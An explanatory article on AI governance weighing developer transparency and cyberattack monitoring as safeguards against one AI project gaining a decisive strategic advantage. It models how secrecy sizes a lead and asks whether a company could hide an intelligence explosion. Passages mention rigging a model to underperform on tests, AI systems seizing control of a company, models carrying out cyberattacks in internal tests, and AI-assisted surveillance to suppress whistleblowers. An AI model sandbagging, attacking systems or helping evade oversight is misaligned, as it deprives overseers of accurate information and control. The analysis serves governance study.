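# Transparency about AI development and monitoring of cyberattacks as safeguards against one project gaining dominance

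## What it would mean for one AI project to dominate, and how transparency is supposed to prevent it

Transparency about AI development, combined with monitoring of cyberattacks, is a proposed safeguard in AI governance against a single AI project pulling so far ahead that nobody else can resist it. An AI project here means a company, state programme or joint effort that builds AI systems under one leadership. Under the proposal, developers would have to disclose their progress, and analysts would study cyberattacks for evidence about AI projects. Governments, rivals and the public would then learn of a dangerous lead while they could still do something about it.

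How seriously people take this danger depends on what they expect of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of the AI itself. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but never gives one actor the means to prevail over everyone else. The safeguard is relevant mainly to people who find the dominance doctrine at least possible.

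### What counts as dominance

The feared position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), give his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes this from a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use that ability to create a singleton.

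Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, puts more weight on the difference between having the ability to dominate and using it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he asks whether a leading project could dominate "if they so choose". In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he adds that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. He can also imagine a benign holder that helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. A decisive strategic advantage is thus a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals, whether or not it does so. On this definition, the danger begins before any hostile act. Because evidence of bad intent may come too late or never, a safeguard has to detect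 the ability itself.

Some definitions are stricter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely, and finds it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, treats the standard as relative, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. For example, a group with a sufficiently lethal engineered virus could wreck the world without being able to rule it.

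A market lead is much weaker than dominance. A company with the best model and the most customers still answers to courts, tax authorities and police, and becoming a monopoly does not by itself change that. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's notes, thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI program could together be worth more than the joint efforts of the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because the copies would work for different parties.

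A project could still gain dominance through economic strength. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a developer whose AI systems replace human workers, giving it an economic advantage large enough to convert into stable control. It also raises the possibility of gaining dominance through extraordinary powers of persuasion, without any attack.

A military advantage also falls short of dominance if the other side can still retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the narrower term "decisive military advantage" and observes that AI could provide one only by undermining a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might do this by locating every hardened mobile launcher, for instance, and calls the result a "strategic monopoly". The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows how hard it is to tell an advantage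 from dominance. One reader commenting on Grace's notes thought that the United States could have bombed its way to world domination before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the ruin of a few cities would not have crippled it.

Grace commented in that exchange that even if the country as a whole could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found that hard. Seizing power inside one country is a different event, because it means controlling one army and one government and leaves foreign states standing. The two may be connected. *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarising a report on the domestic danger, suggests that someone seeking world domination might do best to begin with a coup in the country that leads in AI. Kokotajlo's review describes a similar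 path, in which a corporation takes over the US government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism that its technology makes more effective. The people to warn about a coup are legislators, judges, officers and journalists in that country. Foreign governments also need warning of an attempt at world domination, and the leading country's own government may be running the project that others have reason to fear.

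### What a lead consists of, and who can see it

A project's lead can be measured in time, as how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position, or in ideas, as how many useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. One measure can grow while the other shrinks, and the argument in Kokotajlo's review depends on this.

Compute, the hardware and computing time a project uses to train and run its models, is part of any lead. A frontier developer, a project whose models are among the most capable in existence, needs a great deal of it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model.

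Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they have the necessary chips. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, those whose developers publish the weights, at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply, can matter as much as hardware. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a project with better methods gets far more out of the same chips.

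Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released to the public. Customers and outside testers may never use the unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) nevertheless warns that the dangers of internal deployment can spread to the rest of society, which does not directly benefit from it.

Among the internal uses of AI, believers in the dominance doctrine worry most about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amadori and colleagues explain that, on this view, once AI can do most of the research, the abilities of human experts no longer limit its pace. Each better model speeds up work on the next, and AI may also ease shortages of compute by helping to design and produce faster chips. A project that crosses this threshold with a small lead would then extend it. The result might be an intelligence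 explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI capability. All of this is conjecture, and adherents of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress.

An information asymmetry exists when a developer knows much more about its systems and progress than governments, rivals or the public do. Barnett describes an extreme case in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Milder cases could arise without any intent to deceive. In the discussion under *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on whether a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, its author expects progress to look smooth from inside AI companies and abrupt from outside. If research speeds up while companies keep releasing models to the public at the same rate, each release will be a bigger jump than the last.

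### Transparency, openness and verification

A transparency regime is a set of rules on what AI developers must disclose about their work, to whom, when, and how someone checks it. As a minimum, Barnett proposes mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with protection for employees who blow the whistle. Disclosure need not be public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends "targeted transparency", under which an oversight board shares adequate information about internal deployment with selected parties, so that a consolidation of power does not go undetected.

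Transparency differs from openness, which means publishing a model's weights, code and methods. A developer can tell a regulator that its model now does most of the company's research without sharing any code. Openness narrows a lead by giving the leader's work to everyone, including people nobody would choose to give it to, and Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Telling a regulator that a project is two years ahead does not itself help rivals catch up, so the effect of transparency depends entirely on what people do with the information.

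Verification means checking a disclosure without relying on the discloser's word. Barnett mentions satellite imagery, analysis of power infrastructure and chip supply chain records as ways to do this. As precedent, he cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Rival states would need something comparable for AI if they adopted a plan like *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the plan has the United States and China become extremely transparent about AI research to prevent a race.

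Monitoring cyberattacks would add evidence that developers don't have to volunteer. An attack by an AI system is some evidence of what that system can do. An attack on a developer may mean that someone else now has its model weights or algorithmic secrets. Drawing either conclusion about a particular project requires establishing who, or which AI system, carried out the attack (attribution).

### The argument in five premises

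The idea of monitoring AI projects for a dangerous lead dates back at least to Bostrom's book. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expected that large powers that foresaw an intelligence explosion might want to monitor the people involved or take control, and he cautioned that small projects designed for secrecy would be hard to trace. *AI-enabled coups* also lists transparency about AI capabilities among the protections against a takeover. The full case for combining disclosure with attack monitoring depends on five premises, each of which some people doubt.

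1. **One AI project could gain a large enough lead.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts this because very advanced AI may give no decisive advantage over rivals who are only slightly behind, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) because roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure has not bought the United States a durable gap in capability.

2. **Secrecy helps such a lead grow or go unnoticed.** Against this stand the objections that *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* collects before concluding that a secret explosion is unlikely but plausible: huge data centres are hard to hide, employees talk, foreign spies look, and investors want to see a product.

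3. **Disclosure and attack monitoring would reveal the lead.** A developer with something to hide could skip the telling tests, or arrange for its model to do badly on them.

4. **Those who learn of the lead could act in time.** Barnett sees no clear point of no return that would tell governments when to move, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that transparency alone does not put harms right.

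5. **The regime would not create a greater danger through racing, leaks or a monopoly of information.** News that one project is pulling away could make its competitors redouble their efforts, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that some leaders who feared a rival's monopoly on power might turn to preventive action.

If all five premises hold, the regime makes it less likely that one project ends up able to overpower everyone else. The first premise need not be probable, since even a modest chance of an outcome this bad and this hard to undo may justify some expense. If no project could ever gain such a lead, the regime is unnecessary as a safeguard against dominance, though it might still be useful for other purposes, such as reporting accidents. If it cannot reveal a lead, or reveals one that nobody can do anything about, it costs money and may create false confidence. The regime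 leaves the world in more danger than before only if the fifth premise is false. That premise is a comparison, and judging it requires some estimate of how likely a dominating lead is and how much warning disclosure and monitoring would give.

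## How keeping discoveries secret changes the size of a lead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one AI project could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, even if AI progress is gradual and many companies and countries share in it. He later found a serious mistake in his argument. In the corrected version, whether a project could get that far ahead depends mainly on how much of its progress stays secret.

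### The original argument

Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even though he started from Christiano's forecast of a soft takeoff. Christiano had predicted that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with rapid, continuous growth and no sudden jump by a single project. Many people concluded that no project could get far ahead in such a world, because trade and theft would spread inventions and weaker parties could combine against the strongest.

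Kokotajlo first argued that for much of history, a country 30 years ahead of the rest in technology probably could not have conquered the world, but that after industrialisation it plausibly could have. He pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that in a dogfight, an aircraft could keep shooting down ones built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He conjectured that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed falls from 30 years to between 3 and 0.3 years.

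Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. Kokotajlo thought a project could hold one for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret. Investors or a government might fund it while it did so, and its reputation as the leader would attract talent and more money.

Spies, hackers and defectors would still carry secrets out, but Kokotajlo expected them to speed up much less than research, because they work through human institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its first bomb. In his view, no country achieved dominance during the Industrial Revolution because thieves had whole economies to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company would have to guard its secrets for only a few years, or even months.

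The historical step in the argument is open to doubt. One reader replied that the United States had roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan but still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was unsure what it implied for AI. At the least, it suggests that the 30-year figure is a guess about military technology, and that defeating a country's army is not enough to rule its people.

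### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he had mistakenly assumed a project three years ahead today could still be three years ahead after progress sped up. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

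In a simple model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use a published idea, but only the discoverer can use a secret one until another project finds it independently. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones.

If every project keeps everything secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows, because it has more ideas to work with and so discovers new ones faster. Its lead in time stays the same, because the follower passes through the same stages later. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them widens, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first.

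Real projects also learn from the rest of the world, so Kokotajlo assumed that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public work. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that, on these assumptions, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

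In an example with invented numbers, a leader is 90 ideas ahead of a follower, and 90 ideas a year become public. If the follower discovers nothing itself and all ideas are equally valuable, it needs 12 months to have as many ideas as the leader has now.

Progress now speeds up, and the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own secrets. Its lead of 90 ideas immediately shrinks to just over a month, because the follower can now collect 90 public ideas in that time. Over the next year the leader adds 100 secrets, so its lead grows to 190 ideas, or about 2.5 months. That is about twice as many ideas as at the start, but still a much shorter lead in time than it had before progress sped up.

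If instead the leader learns just as much but 900 of the 1,000 ideas are secret and 100 are public, its lead after a year is 990 ideas. A follower that gains 100 ideas a year would need 9.9 years to gain that many.

In general, suppose the leader starts *L* ideas ahead and gains *N* ideas a year, keeping a share *s* of them secret. After one year, its lead in years is (*L* + *sN*) / ((1 − *s*)*N*). With the numbers above, the lead stays at 12 months if *s* is about 45%. If the share is smaller, the leader ends the year with a shorter lead in time than it had before progress sped up, and if it is larger, with a longer one.

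These results change a great deal if the follower does its own research. In the last two rows of the table, the follower makes half as many discoveries as the leader makes in secret, and those discoveries count towards catching up.

| Leader's new ideas in a year | Follower's own discoveries | Lead in ideas after a year | Ideas the follower gains per year | Lead in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
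| 100 secret, 900 public | 0 | 190 | 900 | 2.5 months |
| 900 secret, 100 public | 0 | 990 | 100 | 9.9 years |
| 100 secret, 900 public | 50 | 140 | 950 | 1.8 months |
| 900 secret, 100 public | 450 | 540 | 550 | 11.8 months |

The lead of 9.9 years thus depends on an idle follower. If the follower is half as productive as the leader, the lead shrinks to just under a year. Even that may be too favourable to the follower, since the example assumes both projects speed up on the same day. If the follower sped up only when it reached the ideas that had sped up the leader, it would repeat the leader's course later, like the second car on the ramp.

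Public disclosure would reduce the share of progress made in secret. If the leader in the second row of the table published 500 of its 900 secrets, its lead after a year would be 490 ideas, and the follower would gain 600 ideas a year. The lead in time would drop from 9.9 years to less than ten months. A confidential report to a regulator would not change the share, but the regulator would learn from it which row matched the real situation.

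### Which kind of lead gives the power to dominate

Kokotajlo's correction is about time, but a reader of his review suggested that a project might gain the power to dominate from the number of things it can do that others cannot. Kokotajlo conceded that his model was "a bit janky" and said that a better one might tie dominance to the lead in ideas. He had no data showing that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year, which would support such a model.

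The share of discoveries kept secret matters on this view too. Suppose that dominance in the example requires a lead of 2,700 ideas, which is 30 years of progress at the old pace of 90 public ideas a year, and that the follower again discovers nothing. A leader that adds 900 secrets a year to its initial 90 reaches that lead in just under three years. If it adds only 100 a year, it needs about 26 years, which gives rivals and governments far longer to respond.

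Despite the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that dominance would probably be possible if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example, though, with 300 secret ideas and 700 public ones, such a corporation's lead would be under seven months after the first year, and it would need almost nine years to get 2,700 ideas ahead. For his estimate to hold, the threshold would have to be lower, or the corporation's research would have to keep accelerating.

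Real discoveries differ in kind and importance. Another reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from an overwhelming advantage in one important capability. If one secret method were enough to disable an enemy's defences, counting ideas would badly understate the danger. The same reader expected later ideas in any field to be harder to find than early ones, so progress would come in bursts as projects opened up new fields. A leader might then gain a large advantage in one field while its rivals were ahead in another.

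### Companies, states and the capture of one by the other

In a passage that Kokotajlo's review quotes, Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead", and that it could eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. But he objected to the idea that a much smaller body, such as a company, could do the same.

One reason was that a company would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending to have more compute than all other projects combined. Christiano thought anything of that size would be better described as a coalition of states. Another reader calculated that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo's 30-year figure was based on large countries, which start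 only a few doublings away from matching it.

Christiano also doubted that a company could hoard its discoveries and stay ahead, because it would fall behind companies that sold one another the use of their private technology and spent the income on further research. This is a good objection if a project withdraws from the market altogether, but a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works. Google does this with its search engine, as one participant in the discussion noted, and AI developers do it when they let customers query a model but keep its weights and training methods secret. A company can therefore keep a large share of its discoveries secret and still have plenty of customers.

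Kokotajlo answered the objection about size by arguing that small groups often gain control of large ones. Cortés landed in Mexico with less than one hundred-thousandth of the region's population and income, and three years later he ruled it. The modern counterpart would be a company taking political control of the US government. Kokotajlo usually assumed that AI systems the company had built or bought had already taken control of the company.

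This reply makes a company's small size less reassuring, but it adds conditions that the model of ideas does not cover. The company must first capture a state, which depends as much on courts, elections and armed forces as on technology. The captured state must then be far enough ahead of other states to overpower them. Christiano's concession applies only to this last step. Both the lead between companies and the lead between countries therefore need watching.

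### How large leads are in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI has a Capabilities Index that combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then held the lead in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

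Measuring leads by model makes companies' leads look shorter than they were. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led continuously for more than six months. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, shows the record passing from one company to another 12 times since March 2023. Some changes at the top were within the margin of error. Still, no single model has since led alone for close to a year, as GPT-4 did.

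People who rely on what is public are the closest real counterpart to the follower in the example, who discovers nothing independently. The lag of open-weight models shows how far the leader is ahead of them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the earlier leader.

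Epoch AI believes these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies do not always release their best models. Tests of particular skills suggest somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. AISI's earlier internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months.

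Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was an average lag of three months and about 7 points, so the lag seems to have grown slightly in general capability, while AISI saw it narrow in cyber. Different tests and periods may account for some of the disagreement.

The lead between countries is similar in size. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

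The index also offers a parallel to Kokotajlo's correction, although it measures progress in points rather than ideas. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. An 8-point gap therefore equalled about a year of progress at the old pace, but equals only a little over six months at the new one.

All these leads are much shorter than 30 years. Some fall within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but that range applies only if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. His correction implies that today's leads would shrink as progress sped up to that rate, unless the leader made a much larger share of its progress in secret. The measured leads therefore give little support to the premise that one project could come to dominate, although they cover only models that outsiders can test.

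### Whether automated research is raising the secret share

Automated AI research is the most plausible way for private discoveries to account for a larger share of a developer's progress. Developers now learn a great deal from published papers, public software and people they hire from competitors. If a developer's own AI systems did most of its research, its private discoveries could multiply while the amount it learned from outside stayed the same. Ideas also spread now when researchers take jobs at other companies, which AI systems do not do.

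In the illustrative example, suppose that automation raises the leader's secret discoveries tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 a year, while 900 ideas a year still become public. After a year the leader is 1,090 ideas ahead, a lead of about 14.5 months, compared with 2.5 months without automation. If automation raised secret discoveries less than about eightfold, the lead would be shorter than the 12 months it was before progress sped up. Automation therefore has to boost in-house research by a very large amount to outweigh the effect of faster progress elsewhere.

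The leader would also have to keep the research system for itself. If it sold access, rivals would use the system too, and everyone's research would speed up. Rivals might build a comparable system anyway. If the recent lags held, anyone could get a system as good as the leader's within months, though the leader's system might speed up its research and lengthen the lag before then.

A reader of Kokotajlo's review argued that keeping discoveries secret becomes easier if research speeds up but the social routes for leaks and spying do not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of leads. He predicted only that dominance is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

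There is some evidence that AI already makes developers more productive. Epoch AI studied contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors merged code representing a very high amount of effort on about 2% of working days. A year later, they did so on about 8%. Epoch regards this increase as a sign that AI helped, but the study covers only one body of code, and writing software is only part of discovering how to build better models.

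Overall progress does not yet show a matching acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If AI systems were already speeding up the research that produces their successors by a large and growing amount, the score should be rising faster over time.

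The index did speed up earlier, in April 2024, and Epoch AI notes a similar change in a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks how long a task a model can complete, and progress on that measure became 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Since a new training method can explain the faster pace, the speed-up is weak evidence that automated research had begun to accelerate itself.

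Programming can get faster while overall progress stays steady. Experiments may still have to wait for compute, or discoveries may be getting harder to find, so that more productive researchers only keep up the old pace. Some of the gains may also be in models that developers have not released.

A bend in the line would not settle the question either, because if AI sped up research equally at every company, the index would rise faster while the leader's lead in time shrank. Estimating the secret share would require comparing what a developer discovers in-house with what it takes from outside, and most of the evidence for that is in the developer's records.

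## Whether a developer could hide rapid progress

A developer probably could not hide the existence of a very large AI project, but it could hide the project's rate of progress for some months. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes the fullest case for worrying about this. It conceded in 2025 that AI companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, so it had to explain why that might change.

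### Why a developer might want secrecy

One motive for hiding progress is fear of theft. A hostile state that stole a system capable of automating AI research could quickly catch up with the leader if it had enough chips to run the system. The author expects companies to tighten security and say less about what their models can do as this danger grows.

A company may also fear its own government. Officials who learned of an intelligence explosion might nationalise the company, particularly if they thought its models could help someone seize power. They might order it to slow down or stop if the public panicked about a catastrophe or mass unemployment. The company may also worry that the news could make competitors try harder.

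Who is kept uninformed depends on the motive for secrecy. A company that fears nationalisation would hide its progress from officials, whereas a government that wants the technology for national security might help the company hide it from everyone else. In the second case, some officials would know, though the author doubts that all the important decision-makers would be well informed.

A developer might also keep a model to itself for ordinary commercial reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who clearly answered whether companies would publicly deploy models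 that meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public deployment and six gave mixed answers.

The most common reason participants gave for expecting internal use, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned scarce compute, since chips serving customers cannot run research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise require $1 million in salaries. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these opinions come from a small, self-selected group.

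### How an AI workforce could keep secrets

A developer might be able to hide an intelligence explosion, according to the secrecy post, because AI systems would be doing much of the work and may keep secrets better than people do. This is a reply to the objection that hundreds of employees would know about it.

The post describes a hypothetical secret military project in North Korea whose staff cannot leave for years, take frequent lie-detector tests and know that someone monitors every conversation. Such measures would make human researchers miserable and slow, but they would have few drawbacks with AI systems. A company can record everything a model reads and writes, erase its memory and stop it from contacting anyone outside. The post acknowledges that recording a model's internal workings is not the same as understanding them.

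A very small team of scientists might then direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior researchers to other teams to avoid a sudden wave of departures that would arouse suspicion. It could use AI to monitor staff computers for whistleblowing and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. AI assistants with access to more information than the employees they served could help each team do its job without revealing the whole project.

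One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would reorganise themselves like this, because they respect their employees' preferences and change slowly. AI workers can also expose a project by misbehaving. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. An unusual attack can therefore alert people to a model that its developer hasn't disclosed.

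### Leaks, data centres, money and spies

Even a small team could include someone willing to talk, but a leak would only help if people believed it. If a researcher announced online that the intelligence explosion had begun, the author expects that many readers would dismiss it as hype. They might be more likely to believe evidence that the AI had caused real harm. Readers of the post suggested that a whistleblower should bring proof, such as logs of the model doing research by itself or a large volume of internal correspondence, which made the author somewhat more hopeful. Another reader pointed out that a company could discredit real leaks in advance by arranging a stream of false ones.

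The objection about leaks still applies, but it is weaker. The fewer people who know, the less likely a leak is in any given month, and whoever leaks will need documents and probably legal protection. If the explosion takes only a few months, even a credible leak may come too late for anyone to respond.

Data centres are much harder to hide than documents. The post includes a satellite image of Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, in which a football field looks tiny. But a company would build most of its data centres before an intelligence explosion began, and their appearance would not show whether the chips were serving customers or running AIs that do research.

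Somebody might calculate that a company had far more computing capacity than its public models needed. They would need to know how many people used those models and how much compute each answer took. The company could distort the calculation by selling a small, cheap model distilled from its best one, meaning trained to imitate it. Satellite images can thus narrow down which projects might be undergoing an intelligence explosion, but they cannot show that one has started.

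The need for money is a stronger objection. The author roughly estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion in the main scenario, with a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have financed projects of that size. Energy companies spent $54 billion on the Gorgon natural gas project, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But those investors knew a good deal about what they were paying for. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

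In response, the author suggests that a company could sell weaker models to the public, or give a few very profitable businesses, such as quantitative finance firms, limited access to better ones. Either would bring in revenue without revealing the best model. A company could also tell its main investors in confidence, though more people would then know the secret. The need for money makes it hard to keep progress secret for years, but a company that has just raised enough for the next year could hide its progress for several months.

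If training the most powerful models requires data from large numbers of users, the company must also keep offering the public models close to its best. The post lists this objection but does not answer it directly, and the objection's strength depends on how future models are trained.

Foreign intelligence agencies would probably look for a secret project and might well find it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts how a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. But an intelligence agency that discovered an intelligence explosion would report it to its own government and might keep it from the public to protect its source. Espionage may therefore prevent one state from surprising another while legislators, courts and the public remain uninformed.

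### How power could build up inside a company

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company might gain enormous power without any visible expansion. Outsiders have followed AI progress partly by watching developers acquire more hardware. If a company's AI systems made rapid progress by improving its software, the company might need few extra chips, and outsiders would lose that sign of progress.

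The report illustrates this with algorithmic efficiency. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, which is the low end of the range Barnett cites for savings in compute. If an internal AI system raised this to a ninefold improvement each year, the company would make a year's ordinary progress in six months, because a ninefold improvement over a year is a threefold improvement every six months.

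Stix and colleagues fear that such a company could acquire abilities now associated with states, including advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without the checks that bind an elected government. Regulators might be too slow to intervene, and employees would lose bargaining power as the company needed fewer of them. A small group with privileged access could then use the models to gain political influence gradually or to carry out a coup.

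The ninefold speed-up is an assumption used to give a sense of scale, and nobody has measured one. Research may also need more chips for experiments than the scenario allows. Buying more chips would leave traces outside the company, but diverting chips that serve customers might leave very few, so progress could stay hidden even if it depended on extra compute.

The report's examples of past secrecy show that developers can hold models back for months, but none includes evidence of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine in late 2022 but didn't unveil it until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that by May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, may never release the models it builds along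 the way.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better documented case. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems.

The public learned of the model by accident about a month later. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system had exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included drafts of a blog post that described the model as far better at coding and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most powerful public model. After Fortune reported the leak, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected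 customers.

On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would give access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with some safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The public could first try a comparable Anthropic model 15 weeks after internal use began.

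Anthropic chose the dates of the announcement and the release. The leak was unintended, but it is weak evidence that secrets come out, because the leaked drafts were for a post that the company was considering publishing. A developer that meant to stay silent would have no such drafts to leak. Some outsiders did see more than the public, because Anthropic let external testers, including government organisations, examine the model for several kinds of serious risk before it published the system card.

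The gap varied by skill. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) compares the model's scores with those of the best public models at the time. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Mythos Preview scored 94.5%, almost level with the 94.3% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the company for not reporting the rate of false alarms in its cybersecurity tests.

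The system card also addresses whether AI sped up the research behind the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the model improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would predict, but attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, the threshold in its safety policy, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders with access to the model could test it, but they would have needed Anthropic's research records to check why it had improved so much.

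The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models reopened after the June release. In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that was noticeably better than Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line, at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily and that the company had no plan to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release. It also saw signs that its models were improving faster at automated research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic estimated Model 2 to be a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

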